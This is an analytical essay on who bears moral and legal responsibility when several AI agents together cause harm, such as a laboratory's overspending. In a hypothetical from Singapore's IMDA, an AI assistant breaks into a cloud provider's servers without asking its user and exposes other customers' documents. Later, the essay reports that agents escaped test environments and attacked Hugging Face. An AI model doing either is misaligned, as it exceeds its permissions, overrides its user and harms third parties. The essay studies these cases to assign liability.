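Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, starts with harms that arise when several harmless acts combine. Alice may intend one act and Bob another without either of them intending the disaster that the two acts cause together. If morality concerns only intentions, there is then nothing to judge, even though the victims are clearly worse off.

Floridi proposes that everyone whose act contributed to the harm should be fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there are grounds for an exception. He bases the idea partly on neural networks, which learn by sending an error back through the network to adjust the connections that produced it, and partly on strict liability, a legal rule that can make someone liable without fault. The aim is to improve the outcomes of the whole network of contributors rather than to punish individuals. Parties that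 know the rule in advance have a reason to check how their work will combine with others' work.

The main objection is that the rule would unfairly make vendor B fully responsible for the overspending, even though its agents obeyed the limit they received. Floridi can answer that this kind of responsibility is a duty to put things right and carries no accusation. But this still conflicts with Matthias's view that it is unfair to hold makers and operators even liable for acts of a machine that they could not predict or control. The rule may also fail to produce action because, as Thompson warns, nobody is likely to deal with a problem when everyone is responsible for it.

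### Naming someone in advance

Thompson proposes that organisations decide in advance who will be responsible if something goes wrong. An organisation would appoint particular people to look for weaknesses in its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster.

The alternative is to look for culprits afterwards, which can be politically difficult. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

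An overseer needs independence and detailed knowledge, but these can conflict because much of the knowledge comes from friendly insiders. Money can also undermine independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to some very risky ones. Thompson favours having an independent board assign an agency to each new security, a proposal the US Congress dropped. A laboratory could likewise choose who tests its combined system instead of leaving the choice to a vendor.

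Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more people. The solution also gives the overseer a duty that is fair only if they have the power to carry it out. Someone answerable for the laboratory's spending would need to see the running total and be able to stop payments.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

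One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which newspapers blamed mainly on "human error". The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

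In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge the company. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers and assessed the risks.

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it cannot show how often operators receive too much blame. The operators in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the public noticed those mistakes first and the decisions behind them later, if at all.

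A person who approves agents' actions is in a similar position. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A clerk at the laboratory who had approved the three orders one at a time would have been the last person to see them and easy to blame. An essay on AIhub says that such workers also prevent many failures by quietly correcting the system's errors, and that the AI gets the credit for the reliability.

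### Could the agents themselves be to blame?

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes a death but intends nothing. The comparison is less obvious for agents that plan and give reasons. The chapter in Smuha's handbook instead argues that blame makes sense only if its target can feel its effects in some way, and that present AI systems cannot. It leaves open whether future ones might, but adds that feeling would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them morally responsible.

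Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be the source of a moral wrong without being responsible in the way a person is, and that people can correct or delete it for that reason. List suggested in 2021 that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents on the same grounds as companies. Even then, the people who deployed an agent could share the blame with it, as a manager can with an employee.

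### Different verdicts on the laboratory purchase

The laboratory overspent by 37,000 pounds. The answers disagree about who is responsible.

| Answer | Who is responsible | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | No person | Whether anyone could have foreseen and controlled the agents' acts |
| Blame for taking the risk | The manager who let the agents pay without review, and perhaps vendors A and C | Whether overspending was a foreseeable kind of failure |
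| Group responsibility | The laboratory as an organisation, and each vendor for its own choices | Whether each organisation could judge and control its part |
| Responsibility without fault | The laboratory and all three vendors, each in full | Whether each contributed to the overspending |
| Roles fixed in advance | Whoever had the duty to watch the total, or whoever failed to assign that duty | What the laboratory and its vendors had agreed |

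The gap argument is weak here because someone should have foreseen the problem. Overspending is one of the most obvious ways for a purchasing system to fail, and ordinary software can add up payments. Matthias's own point about operating manuals helps to identify who should have foreseen it. If vendor C stated in its manual that the agent checks each order separately, the manager should have known that nothing was checking the total. If vendor C promised there that the agent would enforce the whole budget, vendor C is mainly at fault.

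The answers differ most over vendor B, whose agents followed their instructions. Floridi's default would make the vendor fully responsible. On the other views, the vendor is blameless unless it had agreed to watch the total or should have known that orchestrators often pass on a shared limit as if it were an individual one.

The gap is more plausible for harm further away. Suppose a supplier's agent mistakes the laboratory's orders for a lasting rise in demand and reserves the next month's stock for the laboratory, and a hospital then runs out of the same reagent. The laboratory's manager could hardly have expected that, and perhaps nobody else could either. If nobody could, nobody deserves blame for the shortage, but Floridi's rule would still require the companies involved to put it right. An overseer appointed in advance would have to explain to the hospital what happened and change the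 system, whether or not the hospital was legally entitled to compensation.

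## Legal liability across developers, deployers and users

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without deciding who is morally to blame, but the order has to name a person or a company. An AI agent cannot own money or be a defendant, so liability falls on people and companies, such as the developer that built it, the deployer that put it to work or the user who gave it a task.

In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that existing law is hard to apply when agents from several companies work together. The usual rules are based on the idea that a person authorised a particular system and that a court can identify its developer. When an orchestrator picks other companies' agents at run time, no person chooses the combination, and there is often no record of what passed between the agents.

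A court could make the deployer pay without first tracing the chain of delegation, and the deployer could then sue the other parties. Whether this works depends on what each legal rule requires.

### Negligence

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community how negligence and other legal rules would apply to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) states that, in most common-law countries, a person claiming negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than the law requires, and so caused a loss of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable.

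An agent's unexpected behaviour does not necessarily prevent liability, because courts generally ask whether someone could foresee the type of harm, not the way it happened. For example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial losses.

A deployer can still be liable for negligence when its system chooses agents at run time. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US law can hold a company liable for selecting an agent carelessly or supervising it badly. They expect claims to rest on bad supervision when an AI agent, rather than a person, selected the agent that did the harm. It is unclear what courts would accept as good supervision. Nobody can check every action of a busy system, so a court might ask whether the company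 had set limits in software, such as a list of approved agents.

Victims cannot recover their losses through a negligence claim if everyone took reasonable care. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The assistant tries to book her a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep, so the assistant breaks into the cloud company's servers without asking her and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The group thought that Alice and the companies behind the assistant might all have taken reasonable care, and it did not settle who should then bear the loss.

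Proving causation can be easier than it is under the but-for test. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply the "material contribution" rule. Under this rule, several parties that each broke a duty can be liable for a single harm even if no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The three orders in the laboratory purchase fit that pattern, because none was decisive alone. But vendor B's agents kept to the limit they received, so vendor B probably broke no duty.

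### Product liability and component parts

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Under the US component parts doctrine, a parts supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that assembled the parts is responsible if sound parts combine to make a defective product.

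Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that someone chose in advance. It is unclear whether an orchestrator's developer "assembles" a product when the orchestrator itself selects the parts. In the laboratory purchase, the answer might depend on how the agents came together. The laboratory looks like the assembler if it opened accounts with vendors B and C and connected them to the orchestrator, but vendor A does if the orchestrator found them on the open internet. The Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly addresses liability for modern AI agents.

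US courts may also have to decide whether an agent is a product. Gabison and Xian note that software resembles both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Claims about bad services usually require proof of negligence.

### An employer's liability

An employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer took care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in the United States, respondeat superior. Applied to AI agents, it would let victims claim compensation from the deployer without proving that the deployer was careless.

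Vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. For this reason, the UK Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. This obstacle is the same whether a system has one agent or several. Srinivasan instead argues that vicarious liability needs a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that delegation across companies breaks this authorisation. But vicarious liability does not require specific authorisation. A delivery company, for example, can be liable when its driver runs a red light, even though it never authorised that.

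Courts can hold the deployer liable in other ways. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, are "non-delegable", meaning that whoever owes them stays liable for the result even after giving the work to someone else. A court can also treat an agent's statements as the deployer's own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

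### Joint liability

When several parties are jointly and severally liable for the same harm, the victim can collect full damages from any one of them. That party can then claim contributions from the others. If one of them is bankrupt, the others bear its share, and the victim can still recover in full.

The victim must still show that each defendant is liable. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of each handoff, and automatic attribution cannot replace such a record because its accuracy on real failures is low. Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. The same reasoning could help a victim when two vendors were both careless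 and their logs do not show which agent did the damage, but not when only one vendor was careless and nobody can tell which.

### Can the deployer pay first and sue the others?

The reply to Srinivasan is strongest when the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* describes the UK Taskforce's example of a public hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. The patient would not need to know which part of the system failed, however many agents it contained.

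The number of agents also matters little when one company runs them all. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, it would have to prove that OpenAI had committed a legal wrong, but not which of about 700 agents took which step.

The reply is weaker for people who have no contract with the deployer, like the cloud company's customers in Alice's case. If the deployer was careful, these people may have no claim against it. The deployer may also be a private person or a small firm that cannot pay damages.

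Even a deployer that can pay faces the evidence problem Srinivasan describes. To recover the money, it has to show which vendor's agent failed, and it may have only its own logs. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff and a verifiable link between each agent and its developer. Companies that work together regularly can agree on such records in their contracts. A legal requirement would be most useful where agents first interact at run time and no such contract exists.

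The burden may also shift to developers as agents do more by themselves. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the UK Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Most members of IMDA's group thought existing common law could deal with many cases, but expected claimants, particularly consumers, to have serious difficulty proving their claims.

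### California's ban on one defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or company.

Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. The law's wording denies the defence to all of them but leaves open how they would divide the damages. Vendor A could not argue that its orchestrator acted alone, but it could argue that vendor C should have stopped the payments, and vendor C could blame vendor A's instructions. If the records were incomplete, the claimant could fail to prove a case against either.

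### The EU's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from the original text's 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

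The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its preamble confirms that this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

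| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data that the owner does not use for work | Yes |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
| Purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination, where there is no other damage | No |

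Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This matters when harm arises only from a combination of products. For example, two agents might each prescribe a patient a safe dose of paracetamol, but the two doses together could be an overdose. If the overdose damaged the patient's liver, a court could find both agents defective because neither checked what else the patient was taking. The developers would then be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim full compensation from either one. A developer cannot exclude that liability by contract, or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the damage.

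The rule on components is harder to apply to agents that an orchestrator picks at run time. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component was within its control. That covers components the manufacturer connected or supplied itself, and those it authorised others to connect. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands.

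A developer that offers its own catalogue of subagents could be liable for a bad one, while a developer whose orchestrator can call any agent on the internet might not be. This would reward the riskier design, unless courts found such an orchestrator itself defective. The victim could also sue the subagent's developer directly. That developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in instructions from its manufacturer. It is unclear whether a message from an orchestrator would count as such an instruction.

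The directive also makes defects and causes easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It then presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
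- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

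These rules address much of Srinivasan's concern about evidence in cases of physical harm, but the claimant must still identify a particular product that was probably defective. A product that lacks legally required logging functions is also presumed defective, but the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. Developers may try this defence when agents interact in a new way. But the preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

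Each member state must write these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so.

### What the EU AI Act leaves uncovered

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not provide for compensation, and it defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than finance does. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and can seriously affect the EU's market, public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

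These duties apply to each model separately, so several models that each fall below the threshold could form a dangerous system that no model provider would have to assess. The Act's preamble partly addresses this gap by mentioning the effects of interaction and tool use. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, providers should also consider whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, but they can test it only with agents they know about.

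The Act divides other duties between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would not cover buying reagents. A company that combines agents for a high-risk use may become the provider of the whole system. The Act has no specific rule for a system that gains or loses agents while it runs.

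The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the Act and delays the high-risk rules to the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
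| The Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into other products | 2 August 2028 |

The fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's inquiries

The first test of these powers may involve groups of agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

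Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research and development before a product's release. The argument has some merit for the attack on Hugging Face, since nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not planned to release. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. Even if the Commission imposes a fine, that would not compensate Hugging Face.

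### Proposals and guidance

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims. It would have covered companies as well as people, and financial losses as well as injuries. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so businesses that lose money through an AI system must still rely on their contracts and on national law, which differs between member states.

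Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) reports that a new version followed in May and an update in June. The framework advises companies on responsible deployment but does not establish who pays for harm. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* quotes Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, as saying it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes.

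In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Such a rule could give the victims in Alice's case a claim against the model's developer. If models from several developers acted together, a court would still need to decide whose model did what.

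### Who bears the laboratory's 37,000 pounds

Under English law, the laboratory probably has to pay for all three orders. The Solicitors Journal cites *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that a car park's ticket machine could form a contract between the operator and a customer. A supplier that receives an ordinary order at an ordinary price can rely on it, even if the buyer had set a spending limit that the supplier never saw.

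The laboratory could argue that the orders were a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the court upheld the trades because it found that the programmer on the winning side had no knowledge of the mistake when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error. The judges designed both approaches for programs that follow fixed rules, so courts may treat AI agents differently. But the laboratory would probably lose under either approach, because an order for £19,000 of reagents does not look like an error.

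The laboratory's loss may be smaller than the 37,000-pound excess, because it now has a large stock of chemicals. If it can return or use 12,000 pounds' worth of the surplus, it has 25,000 pounds left to recover from the vendors.

| Vendor | Strongest argument for the laboratory | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A (orchestrator) | It turned one shared limit into three separate ones | The contract limits how much vendor A has to pay |
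| B (buying agents) | Its agents placed the orders | They obeyed the limit they received |
| C (payment agent) | It paid more than the total budget | It promised only to check each order separately |

The laboratory's best claim is against Vendor A, since a business that provides a service must normally use reasonable care and skill. If Vendor A's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees of 6,000 pounds, the laboratory would bear the other 19,000 pounds unless a court found the limit unreasonable or another vendor was also liable. A court might also reduce the award if the laboratory was careless in letting agents pay without review.

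If the orchestrator chose vendor C's agent at run time, the laboratory may have no contract with vendor C and would then have to sue for negligence. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* explains that English law generally allows such claims for financial loss only if there is a "special relationship" in which one party voluntarily took on responsibility to the other. A brief exchange between two programs would be weak evidence of such a relationship.

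The Product Liability Directive would not help the laboratory even if it were in the EU, because the laboratory is an organisation and its loss is financial. California's law could stop vendor A from blaming the orchestrator's autonomy, but it does not override a contractual limit on liability.

The reply to Srinivasan is thus right that the loss falls on the deployer, which can sue the others. But the right to sue may be worth little, and better logs would not change that if the contract sets a low limit on liability. The laboratory could have protected itself better through its contracts with suppliers. IMDA's group suggests that a company whose staff review its agents' purchases weekly could negotiate a right to cancel them within a week.

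### Four ways to divide the loss

Srinivasan suggests that legislators could consider joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Insurance could also spread the loss. The choice affects which parties have a reason to prevent future failures.

Suppose vendor C's payment agent keeps no running total, and its customers overspend as a result, losing an average of 1,000 pounds each per year. Adding a running total would prevent the whole loss and cost vendor C 400 pounds per customer. The change is worth making, but vendor C gains from it only if it would otherwise lose more than 400 pounds per customer.

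| Rule | What vendor C expects to pay if it does nothing | Does it add the running total? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, with the cost finally split equally among three vendors | 333 pounds | No |
| Shares by fault, when the records show that vendor C was at fault | 1,000 pounds | Yes |
| Shares by fault, when customers can prove this only 30% of the time | 300 pounds | No |
| Presumption against vendor A, which cannot prove that vendor C was at fault | Nothing | Only if vendor A pays for it or insists on it |
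| Insurance that the customer buys | Nothing | Only if insurers or customers insist on it |

Joint liability protects victims best, because they can collect from whichever liable company has money. It also gives large companies a reason to avoid careless or poorly funded partners. Splitting the damages equally weakens each vendor's reason to prevent harm, especially when there are many vendors. Courts can instead base each company's share of the damages on fault, but they need good records to do so.

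Under *shares by fault*, the company that should have acted pays if the claimant can prove its fault. In the example, the rule works only when customers can prove their case more than 40% of the time. A vendor can lower its expected liability by keeping poor logs, unless the law treats missing logs as evidence against the vendor. The victim also bears the share of any company that is bankrupt or cannot be identified.

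*A presumption against the orchestrator's developer* gives victims a known defendant. It also gives the developer a reason to keep logs, which it would need to shift the loss to someone else. Vendor A could pay vendor C to add the running total, or program its orchestrator to use only payment agents that have one. But vendor A might also have to pay for the mistakes of a deployer that ignored its warnings. It might respond by allowing only a short list of partners, which would make the orchestrator less useful. If the orchestrator is free open-source software, there may be no developer that can pay.

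IMDA's group considered a similar rule, in which the law names one company to compensate the victim first and then lets it claim from the others. Some members worried that liability without fault would treat careful and careless developers alike and make users less careful. Others answered that even careful developers knew agents were unpredictable when they released them. The group discussed limiting the rule to high-risk uses or to consumers, capping the compensation, or covering only harm within one or two links of the agent.

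*Insurance* can pay out quickly without a dispute over which agent failed. An insurer can also reward precautions, for example by charging the laboratory up to 1,000 pounds less a year if its payment agent keeps a running total. Insurers need data on how often such systems fail to set premiums correctly, and little exists. They also depend on their customers not all claiming at once, which might happen after a faulty update to a widely rented agent.
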